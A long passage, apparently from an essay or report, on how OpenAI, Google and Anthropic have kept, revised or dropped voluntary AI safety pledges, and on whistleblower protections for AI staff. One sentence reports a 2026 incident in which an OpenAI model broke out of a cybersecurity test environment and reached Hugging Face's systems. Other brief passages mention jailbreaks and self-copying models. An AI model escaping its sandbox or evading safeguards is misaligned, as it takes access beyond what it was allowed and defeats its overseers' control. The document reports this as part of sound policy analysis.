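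OpenAI said nothing about releasing former employees from their duty to keep its confidential information secret. A former employee could now say that the company neglected safety, but might still face a lawsuit for publishing the test results or compute figures that would prove it. Outsiders need such evidence to tell whether a company has broken a pledge.

### The open letter and the SEC complaint

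Twelve days later, on June 4, thirteen current and former employees of AI companies published an open letter, *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (Hilton, Kokotajlo and colleagues, 2024). They argued that AI companies know a great deal about the risks of their models but have only weak obligations to tell governments, and none to tell the public. They wrote that until governments oversee the companies effectively, current and former employees are "among the few people who can hold them accountable".

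Eleven of the thirteen signatories worked or had worked at OpenAI, and the other two had ties to Google DeepMind. All four current OpenAI employees signed anonymously, which suggests they still feared retaliation after the company's apology. The prominent AI researchers Yoshua Bengio, Geoffrey Hinton and Stuart Russell endorsed the letter.

The signers asked AI companies to make four commitments. Companies would not use contracts or vested equity to stop people from criticizing them over risks. They would create an anonymous way to raise concerns with the board, regulators and an independent expert organization. They would let employees raise concerns in public as long as the employees protected trade secrets. They would not retaliate against anyone who published confidential information about risks after other channels had failed. The signers accepted that people should try the anonymous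 channel first once a good one existed.

OpenAI had already granted much of the first request. The fourth would be a much larger concession for a company, because it would let employees decide when to publish company secrets.

Other whistleblowers went to the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates financial markets. They argued that OpenAI's contracts broke SEC rules against agreements that discourage people from reporting concerns to regulators. They could not complain that OpenAI's models were unsafe, since that was not clearly illegal. They filed the complaint in June and wrote to the SEC's chair on July 1 to ask for an investigation, according to ABC News' *OpenAI whistleblowers ask SEC to investigate the company's non-disclosure agreements with employees*. They also wanted the SEC to fine OpenAI and make it tell employees their rights, heise online reported. OpenAI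 replied that it had already changed its exit process.

The complaint's clearest effect was in Congress. The Washington Post's *OpenAI illegally stopped staff from sharing dangers, whistleblowers say*, published on July 13, quoted a lawyer for the whistleblowers as saying that the SEC had responded, but the newspaper could not establish whether the agency had opened an investigation. The Post got its copy of the complaint letter from the office of Senator Chuck Grassley, an Iowa Republican. Grassley (2024) wrote to Altman on August 1, citing the complaint and the open letter. He asked for the revised agreements and for records of every request employees had made since 2023 to give information to federal authorities. Senator Brian Schatz's office also wrote to OpenAI, asking it to confirm that it would not enforce permanent non-disparagement agreements and to say whether it would honor its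 20 percent compute pledge.

Grassley also cited employees' accounts, published in July, of how OpenAI had "squeezed" safety tests of its model GPT-4o to meet a May launch date. Outsiders would struggle to detect this sort of breach without such accounts. The end of the exit agreements may have made people more willing to talk, but reporters had found anonymous sources inside OpenAI before then.

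### Reporting a danger that is legal

American whistleblower laws mostly protect people who report illegal conduct. A company that breaks a voluntary safety pledge has often done nothing illegal, so an employee who reports it may have no protection. Federal law protects reports of a "substantial and specific danger" to the public only when a government employee makes them. Sayidali and colleagues write that most state laws cover only violations of law, with New York an exception.

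They illustrate the gap with a 2026 incident in which an OpenAI model broke out of its test environment during a cybersecurity evaluation and reached the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. It is unclear whether the law would have protected an employee who had foreseen this and warned the government.

California closed part of the gap in September 2025, when its governor signed the Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), known as SB 53. The law prohibits AI developers from making contracts that prevent certain employees from reporting a catastrophic danger or a violation of SB 53. Because it also requires large developers to publish safety frameworks and follow them, an employee who reports a breach of a framework may now be reporting something illegal.

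Large developers must also let these employees report concerns anonymously inside the company. According to Greenberg Traurig's *California Expands Whistleblower Retaliation Protections for Employees in the AI Sector* (2025), a company must update the employee monthly on its investigation and give its officers and directors a summary of reports every quarter. This would make it harder for directors to claim they did not know about a problem.

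These protections cover few people and only extreme dangers. They apply to employees responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risks of critical safety incidents (Davis Wright Tremaine, *California Enacts AI Frontier Model Disclosure Law*, 2025). A product engineer who learned that the testers had skipped a step would probably not be covered. Winshell (2025), in *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections*, reported that late amendments had narrowed eligibility. The danger also has to be catastrophic, which the law defines as more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage. An employee who feared a smaller disaster would have to show that the company had violated SB 53.

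A proposed federal law would cover more people and more kinds of danger. Grassley and five other senators from both parties introduced the *AI Whistleblower Protection Act* in May 2025. It would protect employees, contractors and former staff who report that a company has failed to respond properly to a "substantial and specific danger", even if the company has broken no law. It would also protect those who report security flaws that might let someone steal an advanced model. Anyone who suffered retaliation could get their job back and receive double their lost pay. No contract, including an agreement like OpenAI's, could waive these rights.

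The bill would also make retaliation easier to prove. In January 2026 OpenAI dismissed a senior safety executive weeks after she objected to a product launch. The company gave an unrelated reason, which she disputes, and Sayidali and colleagues write that almost no one can prove such a firing was retaliation. Under the bill, which borrows its rules of proof from an aviation safety law, an employee would only have to show that her report contributed to the dismissal. The company would then need clear and convincing evidence that it would have dismissed her anyway.

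However, the bill protects only reports to officials, Congress and people inside the company, not those to journalists. It could therefore increase the regulatory pressure on a company that breaks a pledge without doing much to inform customers or potential recruits. It also might not have covered reports about the compute pledge, since a shortage of chips for long-term research is hard to describe as a specific danger.

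Congress has not passed the bill. It went to committee in May 2025 and was still there in June 2026, according to LegisLetter's *S. 1792* (2026). That month, Grassley and Democratic Senator Chris Coons proposed nearly the same protections as an amendment to the annual defense bill, which Congress almost always passes. The defense bill was still unfinished in mid-October. The full House had passed its version, but in the Senate only the Armed Services Committee had approved one, according to Cooper and Burke's *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate 2027 National Defense Authorization* (2026).

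Some developers have published their own rules in the meantime. OpenAI released a policy on raising concerns in October 2024. In Version 2.2 of its RSP, Anthropic promised staff an anonymous way to report breaches of the framework and said it would not use non-disparagement agreements to stop people from raising safety concerns publicly. These policies can cover dangers that the law does not. But they are also voluntary pledges, so a company can revise them, and an employee who relies on one has to trust the employer she is complaining about.

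### Why OpenAI gave way

On May 17, 2024, Piper exposed OpenAI's exit agreements, and four days later Kahn reported that the company's Superalignment team had never received the compute it was promised. OpenAI dropped the agreements almost at once but did not provide the compute. Both cases involved the same company and employees and drew similar press attention, so something about the complaints themselves must explain the different responses.

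OpenAI dropped the agreements only after the public found out about them, though the low cost made that decision easier. OpenAI said that it had never canceled anyone's equity, so promising not to do so cost it no money, while the compute pledge was expensive to keep. It did give up a way to silence critics, which was probably worth something. Cost alone cannot explain why the change came in May 2024, because it would have cost just as little at any time since 2019. Kwon's team had known of the problem for about a month, and that spring OpenAI was still telling people to sign within seven days.

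The case was also unusually easy to prove, because the exit papers stated their terms and carried executives' signatures, whereas the compute pledge was ambiguous. OpenAI made its first concession when Altman apologized, before Vox had published any documents. It released people from terms they had already signed only after Vox had obtained the papers and begun asking about the signatures. That order suggests that the documents led to the larger concession, though executives were also facing questions from staff by then.

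The third explanation is that the agreements put money at risk for any employee who might one day leave, including people with no interest in the long-term dangers of AI. Sources told Vox that the first article caused a "firestorm" inside OpenAI. As in November 2023, almost the whole staff had a reason to be angry at the same time. By contrast, when the Superalignment team lost its compute, few people outside the team lost anything.

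This explanation also fits Karpoff's finding that companies lose more when they harm the people they deal with than when they harm strangers. One objection is that departing employees had faced the same threat for years without getting the terms changed. But those who signed could not mention the agreement, and many of their colleagues may not have known they would be asked to sign it. Their shared interest could have little effect until Piper told them about the terms.

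The evidence does not show which of these explanations mattered most, but few breaches of a safety pledge have all three advantages. A company that skips a safety test mainly endangers strangers, the proof is usually confidential, and fixing the problem may delay a launch.

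## Late safety reports and looser frameworks at OpenAI and Google in 2025

In 2025 Google released its most capable model without a safety report, OpenAI loosened its Preparedness Framework, and Google dropped a pledge not to build AI for weapons. The chance of discovery, *p*, was close to 1 each time, because outsiders can see a missing report or a change to a public policy without a leak. Critics obtained late documents and some explanations, but there is no sign that either company restored a term it had removed.

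### The missing report on Gemini 2.5 Pro

Google had promised more than once to publish safety information about its models. At the White House in July 2023, it pledged to publish a report, including safety test results, on every major public release more powerful than the existing state of the art. That October it accepted a similar code from the G7. In May 2024 it and 15 other companies signed further pledges at a summit in Seoul. Under the UK and Republic of Korea governments' *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), signatories agreed to assess a model's risks before deploying it, provide "public transparency" about how they do so, and explain what part governments and other outsiders play.

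Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro on March 25, 2025, without publishing anything about its safety tests. On April 9, Nolan and Kahn (2025), in *Google’s latest AI model is missing a key safety report*, called this an apparent violation of all three promises. A Google spokesperson had told them a week earlier that the company had tested the model before release and that a report was "forthcoming". Gemini's head of product, Tulsee Doshi, said that Google considered the release "experimental" and would publish a model card, its usual form of safety report, with the production version. But TIME reported that Google had opened the model to all of its hundreds of millions of free users days before she said this.

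The model card appeared on April 16, 22 days after the release. Kevin Bankston of the Center for Democracy and Technology, a Washington think tank, called it "meager" (Kahn and Nolan, 2025, *Google released safety risks report of Gemini 2.5 Pro*). He thought that Google either had not finished its tests before the release or was holding back the results until every user had the model. Google said it had tested the model before releasing it, but a short card published afterward could not prove this.

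On April 28 Google added a 17-page document on specific tests. It reported "significant" but not yet dangerous improvements in areas including hacking, and mentioned outside testers without naming them. A longer report followed in late June.

The campaign group PauseAI UK then organized an open letter to Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind. Sixty British parliamentarians had signed it when it came out on August 29, according to *British lawmakers accuse Google DeepMind of ‘breach of trust’* (Nolan, 2025). *Letter to Sir Demis Hassabis* (PauseAI UK, 2025) asked Google to count a model as deployed once the public can use it and to publish a timetable for future safety reports. It also asked Google to name the government agencies and other outsiders that tested each model, and to say when they tested it.

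Google replied that it was fulfilling its commitments and that outsiders, including the UK government's AI Security Institute, had tested the model. It also gave TIME the names of three other testers. In April it had not answered reporters who asked whether the institute was involved. But Google had shared the model with the institute only after March 25, too late for the findings to affect the decision to release it.

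Whether Google broke its word is less clear than the letter suggests. Neither the White House pledge nor the Seoul commitments set a deadline for publication. Under the Seoul text, companies are to consider outside tests only "as appropriate", and to share confidential details with their home government, which for Google is the United States. Even the campaigners' background paper, PauseAI's *Google’s violation of the Frontier AI Safety Commitments*, accuses Google of violating only the "spirit" of the promise to assess risks before deployment. It uses "explicitly violated" only for Google's failure to say whether governments had tested the model, which Google at least partly corrected in August.

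Other developers also published late or not at all. OpenAI released its Deep Research tool in February 2025 and published the safety report 22 days later. In April it said that GPT-4.1 would get no report because it was "not a frontier model", although the company advertised it as more capable than GPT-4o, which had a report. Elon Musk's company xAI released Grok 4 in July and had not published a report on it by the end of August. Google and OpenAI defended themselves with their definitions of "experimental" and "frontier" respectively, and the pledges left them room to do so.

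The lawmakers' letter carried little threat of legislation. Of the 63 signatories PauseAI UK now lists, 14 sat in the 650-seat House of Commons. The others sat in the House of Lords or in the Scottish, Welsh and Northern Irish legislatures. Peter Kyle, the technology secretary, had said before the 2024 election that he would require leading AI companies to share their safety tests. By February 2025 the government had reportedly delayed its plans in order to align with the Trump administration's hands-off approach. The regulatory cost *R* of a late report was therefore small in both the UK and the US.

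### What public documents can show about compliance

A missing report is unusually easy to notice. In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) tried to check all eight White House commitments from public documents. Seven companies signed in July 2023, eight more in September, and Apple in July 2024. Their promises included testing their models for dangerous abilities, rewarding outsiders who report weaknesses, and protecting the weights of unreleased models.

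The researchers divided the commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators taken from the original wording, such as whether a company has a program to detect insider threats. A company earned a point if documents it had published by the end of 2024 showed that it met the indicator. Two researchers independently scored all 16 companies on every indicator. They agreed on 76 percent of the 480 scores, and the whole team settled the rest by discussion.

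The average score was 53 percent. OpenAI came first with 83 percent, followed by Anthropic with 80 and Google with 77, while Apple came last with 13. The companies did worst on protecting model weights, where 11 of the 16 scored zero and the average was 17 percent. (The paper also gives an average of 23 percent, which results from counting Palantir's score as 100 percent, as its tables do, instead of zero, as its text does.)

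A score of zero means that the researchers found no adequate public evidence, and doesn't establish a breach. The companies had promised to publish reports on their models' abilities and risks, but not to document how they kept the other commitments. Describing security in detail might also help someone steal a model's weights. Wang and colleagues accept this, but point out that at least one company met each of the three indicators on weights, so the others could probably disclose more without harm.

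High scores are also hard to interpret. The average for labeling AI-made audio and images was 92 percent, partly because companies that make neither passed automatically. Meta earned a point for protecting children through its work with child-safety organizations, although encryption on its platforms prevents the detection of child abuse. The researchers used no press reports or leaks, so Kahn's account of the missing compute could not count against OpenAI, which earned its point for advancing safety research in the same year that it closed the Superalignment team. Google scored 86 percent on public reporting three months before it released Gemini 2.5 Pro without a report.

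The scores also cannot show whether signing changed anything. The companies that signed in July 2023 averaged 69 percent and those that signed in September averaged 45 percent, but Wang and colleagues suspect that the first group's practices already fitted the commitments better. King and Lenox could test Responsible Care because American factories had to report their emissions whether or not their owners had joined. Wang and colleagues had no comparable figures for AI developers, and recommend that future commitments require companies to publish evidence of what they have done.

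### OpenAI's clause about its rivals

In April 2025 OpenAI publicly revised its safety framework in a way that could make later retreats easier. According to *OpenAI updated its safety framework* (Goldman and Kahn, 2025), the company had previously said it would not release a model that presented more than a "medium" risk. Under the new version, it may release a model that reaches its High capability threshold once safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm. By the framework's definition, harm is severe if it kills or gravely injures thousands of people or does economic damage in the hundreds of billions of dollars.

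This rule is not necessarily weaker, since a powerful model with good safeguards may be safer than a less capable one without them. Much depends on how strictly OpenAI judges its safeguards. An internal group of safety leaders makes recommendations, but the company's leadership decides, with oversight from a board committee.

The update also contained an escape clause, which Anthropic's framework has included too. OpenAI wrote in *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) that "we may adjust our requirements" if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. Before doing so, it would confirm that the risks had changed, publicly acknowledge the adjustment, judge that it did not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, and keep its safeguards "more protective", presumably than its rival's. Outsiders could check the public acknowledgment, but they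 would mostly have to trust OpenAI on the rest.

There is a reasonable case for such a clause. Suppose a competitor has already released a model that can help a novice make a biological weapon. If OpenAI then held back its own model, it would protect fewer people and lose customers. But the clause weakens the pledge when competition makes it hard to keep. A rival's release raises *G*, the gain from lowering safeguards. The clause lets OpenAI lower them without breaching its framework, so it avoids much of the penalty for a breach.

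The clause may also affect OpenAI's pause pledge. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) lists AI self-improvement, biological and chemical weapons, and cyberattacks as the three dangers OpenAI tracks most closely. A model reaches the High threshold for self-improvement if it has the same effect as giving every OpenAI researcher a very capable mid-career engineer as an assistant.

The Critical threshold is much higher. A model reaches it if it is a superhuman research scientist, or if it cuts the time OpenAI needs to develop a new generation of models to a fifth of the 2024 time and sustains that pace for several months. OpenAI pledges to halt further development at that point until it has specified safeguards that meet a Critical standard. But Goldman and Kahn reported that the company would consider releasing a model with a "critical risk" if a competitor had already released a similar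 one.

Experts disagreed about the revision. Several praised OpenAI for its clearer risk categories and for paying more attention to models that might copy themselves or evade safeguards. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, was glad to see an update but objected that OpenAI no longer required safety tests of fine-tuned models (those adapted by further training). He wrote that the company was "quietly reducing its safety commitments". Gary Marcus, a longtime critic, thought the clause about rivals foreshadowed a race to the bottom, and said competitive pressure, not safety, governed OpenAI's decisions.

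OpenAI had also stopped testing models before release for their ability to persuade or manipulate people. It said it would handle this danger by restricting political uses of its products and watching for misuse. One outside safety researcher told Goldman and Kahn that the change seemed reasonable because persuasion is hard to measure before release. Oren Etzioni, who founded an organization that fights AI-manipulated content, called dropping the tests a mistake because the models were becoming so persuasive.

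Two analyses found that even the new terms committed OpenAI to little. The blog ailabwatch, in *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, found the structure more sensible than before, but noted that the sections on safeguards generally did not state how sure OpenAI had to be that the safeguards worked. *The 2025 OpenAI Preparedness Framework does not guarantee any AI risk mitigation* (Coggins, 2025) reaches the conclusion in its title by comparing what the framework permits with what it claims. A framework this permissive is hard to break, so critics may have few occasions to penalize OpenAI for doing so.

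The changes were also hard to attack as a broken promise because OpenAI gave its reasons when it announced them, and the Seoul commitments let signatories change their approach if they explain why in public. Signatories also pledge not to develop or deploy a model if they cannot keep its risks below set thresholds, but each company sets its own thresholds, so it can move them and still comply.

### Google's weapons pledge

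According to Wildeford, in *The promises and perils of voluntary commitments for AI safety*, employee protests over Project Maven in 2018 led Google to give up the disputed military contract and make a much broader pledge to no longer develop AI for weapons or surveillance.

Google removed the pledge in February 2025, less than seven years after making it, citing competition and a complex geopolitical landscape. Wildeford sees an earlier sign of the change in Project Nimbus, a $1.2 billion contract with Israel from 2021, and notes that Google dismissed employees who protested against it. He accepts that the new policy may have been justified, but objects that companies make bold commitments while the public is paying attention and can drop them later with few immediate consequences.

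Whatever objections staff raised internally, they evidently did not force a reversal in 2025 as they had in 2018. One likely reason is that Maven gave them a specific contract to oppose and a deadline for Google to decide on renewal. When Google deleted the pledge, it allowed itself future work but did not announce a project that employees could refuse to build. The dismissals over Nimbus had also shown employees that they could lose their jobs by protesting, which weakened their bargaining position in Belfield's sense.

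Google also had less to lose by conceding in 2018. It gave up one contract and promised to forgo work it was not yet counting on. By 2025 it believed that competition and international tension made such work more important, so *G* had grown. The pledge would have held only if *V*, the loss from revising it, had grown as well, and there is no sign that it had.

### What scrutiny obtained

Scrutiny worked best on Google's safety reports, where complying took little extra work. Google said it had already tested Gemini 2.5 Pro, so it only had to write up the results. It published three documents in about three months, each more detailed than the last. Some of this would probably have happened anyway, since Google had promised a report before Nolan and Kahn's first article appeared. Google's disclosure of its outside testers' names is better evidence that pressure had an effect, because it gave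 them to TIME in August after leaving them out of its own reports.

The lawmakers' other two demands would have constrained every later release. If Google had agreed that a model counts as deployed once the public can use it, it could no longer have explained a missing report by calling the release "experimental". Google's published reply offered neither that definition nor a timetable. Similarly, removing its new clause would have left OpenAI less room to respond to rivals, and restoring its weapons pledge would have ruled out military work for Google.

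Bankston argued in April 2025 that if developers kept missing their commitments, lawmakers would have to write transparency requirements that companies "can't shirk". California did so that September. OpenAI has since published a second document, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, to explain how its practices fit California's law and the European Union's code of practice for AI models. The document calls the Preparedness Framework "the foundation" of OpenAI's approach to the most serious risks and says OpenAI will keep revising that framework. DeepMind updated its Frontier Safety Framework the same month Google dropped the weapons pledge, and METR still counted it among the frameworks in force in December 2025.

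Etzioni and other critics had not persuaded OpenAI to restore the persuasion risk it had removed from the Preparedness Framework, but the company's second document, written for regulators, also covers the similar danger of "harmful manipulation".

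## Anthropic's removal of its pause pledge in February 2026

On February 24, 2026, Anthropic removed the pause pledge from its Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP). For more than two years, the company had promised to stop training or releasing models if its safeguards fell behind the models' abilities. Its leaders had cited that promise as evidence that the company could withstand market pressure, according to a TIME report quoted in Enterprise AI World's *Anthropic Rolls Back AI Safety Pledge*. Some of the people who had taken the pledge most seriously accused Anthropic of breaking its word. Three months later, investors valued the company at $965 billion, more than OpenAI.

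OpenAI and Google had loosened pledges the year before, but their reputations depended less on those pledges than Anthropic's did on its pause pledge. If *V*, the loss from revising a pledge, is ever large, it should have been large for Anthropic.

### How the pledge changed

The first RSP, from September 2023, sorted models into AI Safety Levels, each with its own required safeguards. Anthropic based these on the biosafety levels that laboratories use for dangerous organisms. It placed its own models at level 2, meaning they showed early signs of dangerous abilities but could not reliably help anyone cause a catastrophe. A level 3 model would substantially raise the risk of catastrophic misuse or show a limited ability to act on its own. Anthropic committed, in bold type on the second page, to "pause the scaling and/or delay the deployment of new models" whenever its ability to build them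 exceeded its ability to follow the safety procedures.

The policy also set out how a pause would work. Anthropic would test a model for dangerous abilities each time its effective compute, a measure that combines processing power with improvements in training methods, had grown fourfold. It designed the tests to give a warning before the model became dangerous. If a test gave that warning and the next level's safeguards were not ready, the company would stop training and study the danger. It could resume once the safeguards were in place, or with new tests if the old ones proved too cautious. If the model had already reached the next level, Anthropic would lock down its weights and consider deleting them. The company also promised to manage its finances so that it could afford a pause.

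This version gave Anthropic almost no room to cite competitors as a reason not to pause. A footnote stated that the danger from other companies' language models would not justify danger from Anthropic's. The policy allowed an exception only in an "extreme emergency", such as a rogue state building AI so recklessly that a global catastrophe was imminent, and Anthropic would use it only in consultation with governments. In *Responsible Capability Scaling*, a response to the British government, Anthropic wrote that it was adopting the policy "unilaterally" and called the pause commitment perhaps the policy's most notable aspect.

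Williams and Freund, of the AI governance research organization GovAI, point out in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* that Anthropic widened the escape clause in the second version, from October 2024. Under the wording in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025), the company might lower its safeguards if any other developer was about to pass a threshold without equivalent protection and so posed a serious risk to the world. Anthropic reasoned that its own models would then add little to the danger. In return, it would acknowledge the overall risk, including from its own models, and press the US government to regulate. A careless competitor could now trigger the clause, which Anthropic had originally written for something like a rogue state. The new wording was in a footnote on page 13, while the pause pledge still opened the document.

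The third version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) separates what Anthropic plans to do by itself from what it thinks the whole industry should do. Anthropic promises to maintain its existing level 3 protections against chemical and biological weapons. It also promises to publish a Risk Report every three to six months and a Frontier Safety Roadmap, a list of goals that it describes as "not hard commitments". The most demanding safeguards appear only as recommendations for the industry, and Anthropic writes that it "cannot commit to following" them unilaterally. One of these safeguards, which Anthropic had required of itself in the 2025 version, is security strong enough to stop a hostile state from stealing the weights of a model that can automate AI research.

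An appendix lists two situations in which Anthropic would still delay a very capable model. In the first, Anthropic has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have such a model, and it would delay only while it believed it had a significant lead. In the second, it has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model can show that the risk is contained. Neither applies in a close race with even one careless competitor, the situation that most worries Anthropic.

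Williams and Freund describe this as a change of starting point. Anthropic used to start from strong safeguards and could lower them if others were careless. It now starts from weaker ones and will strengthen them if others do the same or if it has a clear lead. The change matters most when Anthropic doesn't know how careful its competitors are, which it expects to be often. In those cases the weaker safeguards now stay in place, whereas the old policy would have kept the strong ones.

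In April 2026, Anthropic added a sentence to its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (version 3.1) in which it stated that it "would strongly consider pausing" to make its models safer even outside the situations in the appendix. Anthropic called the changes in this version mostly clarifications, and the sentence does not oblige it to pause.

### Anthropic's reasons

Anthropic mainly argues that one company cannot make AI safe by stopping. It says that if it paused while others continued, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace, and Anthropic could no longer do safety research on the most advanced models. Jared Kaplan, its chief science officer, told TIME that unilateral commitments made little sense "if competitors are blazing ahead" (quoted in Slashdot's *Anthropic Drops Flagship Safety Pledge*).

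Anthropic gave three further reasons in its announcement. First, its thresholds had proved ambiguous. Its models passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so the company could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low, but the tests did not show that the risk was high. A long laboratory trial had not settled the matter, and by the time such studies finished, more powerful models were available. Second, American politics had turned against regulation. Third, the higher safety levels might require things no company could do alone, such as security against the most capable state hackers, which the research organization RAND had described as "currently not possible". Anthropic could have defined those levels to be easy to meet, but it thought this would defeat the purpose of the policy.

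These reasons are plausible, but Anthropic already had rivals in 2023, when it wrote the footnote about other companies' models to avoid a "race to the bottom". By 2026 it was much closer to the levels at which the pledge would become expensive, and it had more business to lose. A week before the change, *Anthropic was supposed to be a 'safe' alternative to OpenAI* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) reported that chief executive Dario Amodei had admitted that the company struggled to balance safety with profits.

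### Karnofsky on embarrassment

Holden Karnofsky, who led the work on the third version, published a much longer explanation the same day. He had worked with METR on the original idea for such policies in 2023, joined Anthropic full-time in January 2025, and began pushing for the change the following month. He is married to Daniela Amodei, Anthropic's president and Dario's sister, so he has a strong personal and financial interest in the company. He wrote in his own name and conceded several points unflattering to Anthropic.

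Karnofsky thinks a safety pledge can work even if it can be broken, because a company that has publicly linked a standard to safety will be embarrassed if it falls short, and its staff will work hard to avoid that. He hoped such policies would push companies to prepare safeguards, give regulators tested practices to draw on, and help people agree on how dangerous the models were. He never expected the policies to bring about a long voluntary pause.

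Karnofsky's best example is resistance to jailbreaks, prompts that trick a model into giving help it should refuse. Under the level 3 standard, Anthropic had to make it hard to extract help with chemical and biological weapons. Its researchers built classifiers, separate AI systems that screen what users ask and what the model answers. Karnofsky believes they prioritized this work largely because of the RSP.

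Besides building the classifiers, engineers had to fit them into the company's products and keep them cheap to run. Other staff had to deal with customers whose harmless questions had been blocked, decide who deserved an exemption, and make sure that partner companies selling access to Claude applied the same protection. Most of these people had other priorities, and some had their own opinions about what was dangerous. They all knew from the RSP that the company's leaders had publicly set this goal, so anyone who obstructed it could expect objections. Once Anthropic had published a report on these safeguards, staff who wanted to weaken one would point out that they would have to explain the change in the next report.

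People who might otherwise have neglected the work did it because colleagues could point to a public promise. This employee pressure differed from the kind Belfield described, since nobody threatened to resign. Outsiders contributed mainly because they might see the company fail to keep its promise.

It is difficult to check how much of this the RSP caused. Karnofsky saw the work from inside, but he helped invent the policy and is judging what would have happened without it. Anthropic reports that some other companies have built similar classifiers. They may have been following its example, as Anthropic hoped, or they may have had their own reasons, which would have led Anthropic to build classifiers even without the RSP. Karnofsky is also unsure whether the project deserved all the effort it received.

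Karnofsky is less positive about the RSP's effect on security. It led Anthropic to hire more security staff and to concentrate on a few measures against the theft of model weights, especially limits on how fast data can leave its systems. He worries that the company neglected duller improvements that would have protected it against more kinds of attack. Staff also disagreed about whether the standard required Anthropic to stop even a technically skilled employee with authorized access from stealing a model, a goal he considers unrealistic in the time available. In May 2025, the month it activated the level 3 protections, Anthropic revised the standard to exclude sophisticated insiders in general. Until then, the standard had excluded only the most sophisticated insiders working for a state.

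The mechanism failed when the company turned to level 4. Anthropic had never fully defined that level, but staff understood that it would involve protecting model weights from state-backed hackers. Its leaders thought there was a reasonable chance that they would build models needing such protection within two years. Karnofsky saw no way to have that protection ready by then without pausing, perhaps for years, or slowing down almost as much. The teams could gamble on long shots, or make gradual improvements and hope that the deadline came late, but they no longer had the urgency that had driven the level 3 work.

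Karnofsky concluded that a pledge motivates people best when the goal is ambitious but achievable, just as he runs faster when trying to beat his own record than when trying to beat the world record. The Roadmap follows this idea. Anthropic no longer promises to delay a model if it misses one of the Roadmap's goals, but he expects that embarrassment, annoyed managers and performance reviews will still motivate staff.

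His account fits the earlier cases. Google published its late safety reports and OpenAI dropped its exit agreements, and neither company gave up much by doing so. Embarrassment seems able to outweigh a moderate *G*, the gain from breaking a pledge, even when that gain includes avoiding months of tedious work across a large company. A developer would lose far more from a pause lasting years than from embarrassment.

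### The incentive not to declare a threshold reached

Anthropic decides for itself whether a model has crossed one of its thresholds. Under the old policy, if it had found that a model needed level 4 security, it would have had to slow down or stop, and the people making the judgment knew this. Karnofsky wrote that he felt enormous pressure to find that the models lacked the relevant abilities or that the safeguards were on track. He does not think this pressure led the company to make any unreasonable judgments.

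Outsiders cannot easily confirm that. Anthropic judged that month that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed the research-automation threshold, but an honest team and a team looking for a reason to continue could both have reached that conclusion. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (2026), thought that by then the company was mostly releasing models whenever it found its own arguments reasonable.

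Any pledge that depends on a company's own measurements has a weakness, because the company can avoid the penalty for breach by never finding that the pledge applies. A higher penalty should make the company more careful, but it also means that staff will want stronger evidence before they make such a finding. Companies with climate targets can similarly stop reporting their emissions, though anyone who looks can at least see that the reports have stopped.

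One way to reduce this pressure is to attach milder consequences to the finding, as Karnofsky did. He expects Risk Reports to be more honest because Anthropic can now admit that a model is dangerous without having to stop work on it. The drawback is that Anthropic can keep working on a model it has found to be dangerous.

The other way is to let someone else make the finding, and Anthropic took a small step in this direction. Under version 3.0, it must obtain an outside review when a report covers a model that could greatly speed up research and omits information a reader would need to judge the risk. The reviewers cannot have a financial interest in Anthropic and may publish their disagreements, but the company chooses them and still makes the decision. Karnofsky defended the high threshold for this requirement by saying that few suitable reviewers existed, though he thought it should ideally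 be lower.

### Whether Anthropic broke a promise

By the definitions used here, Anthropic revised its pledge and did not breach it. The first RSP allowed changes that the board approved after consulting the Long-Term Benefit Trust and that the company published before they took effect. The board and Amodei approved the third version unanimously, according to Slashdot's summary of TIME's report. Anthropic had not said that the old policy would have stopped any model it was training or selling.

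The critics answer that employees had told them something stronger. Oliver Habryka, who runs the forum LessWrong, wrote that Anthropic staff told him more than a dozen times that the RSP bound the company to a mast, as Odysseus had his crew tie him to his ship's mast so that he could not steer towards the Sirens. According to Habryka, employees also said they were ready to pause if they could not protect their models from state-backed hackers. He had been asking because he believed that Anthropic had already broken a promise not to advance the state of the art in AI, and they offered the RSP as the commitment he could hold the company to.

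Mowshowitz reproduces an exchange in which a critic complained that the RSP did not make clear when Anthropic would pause. Evan Hubinger, a researcher at the company, replied that the conditions were "very clear", quoted the relevant sentence in bold type, and called such criticism lazy. After Anthropic removed the pledge, Hubinger maintained that he had meant only that the policy stated the conditions, and had not promised that they would never change. Few readers would have taken his words that way at the time, though the reading is possible.

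*Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy and Long-Term Benefit*, a LessWrong discussion from before 2026, includes the complaint that Anthropic had presented the RSP misleadingly, because the policy did not strictly require a pause. People who read the footnotes could have known this, but many relied on what employees told them.

It is harder to establish how much anyone lost by relying on the pledge. One commenter on Karnofsky's post wrote that people had made career decisions because of the pledge. Karnofsky agreed that this was probably partly true but was surprised by how few specific examples he had seen. Ruben Bloom, another critic, said that employees had justified working at Anthropic to him in 2022 by saying it would not push the frontier of AI, and that they pointed to the RSP when the company abandoned that idea. If people did take jobs on this basis, they are trading partners in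 Karpoff's sense, though they would be slow to complain in public while they still worked there.

Habryka does not think Anthropic should have kept the policy. He called the old RSP "obviously unworkable" and said the company should never have published it. But he thinks people who break promises should answer for it, even when breaking them is right. In his view, Anthropic and its staff gained a great deal from the pledge because it gave staff social permission to work at a company racing to build dangerous technology.

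Mowshowitz similarly argues that Anthropic must face consequences for going back on its word. He does credit the company for announcing the change before it had to act on it, which he considers more honest than breaking the pledge quietly or rewriting it just before a release. Karnofsky had complained that people treated the RSP as sacred and assumed that any loosening was dishonorable. Mowshowitz replied that this anger was the enforcement mechanism, because a company has no reason to keep an inconvenient pledge if nobody minds when it drops one. He now wants Anthropic to call its plans intentions rather than commitments.

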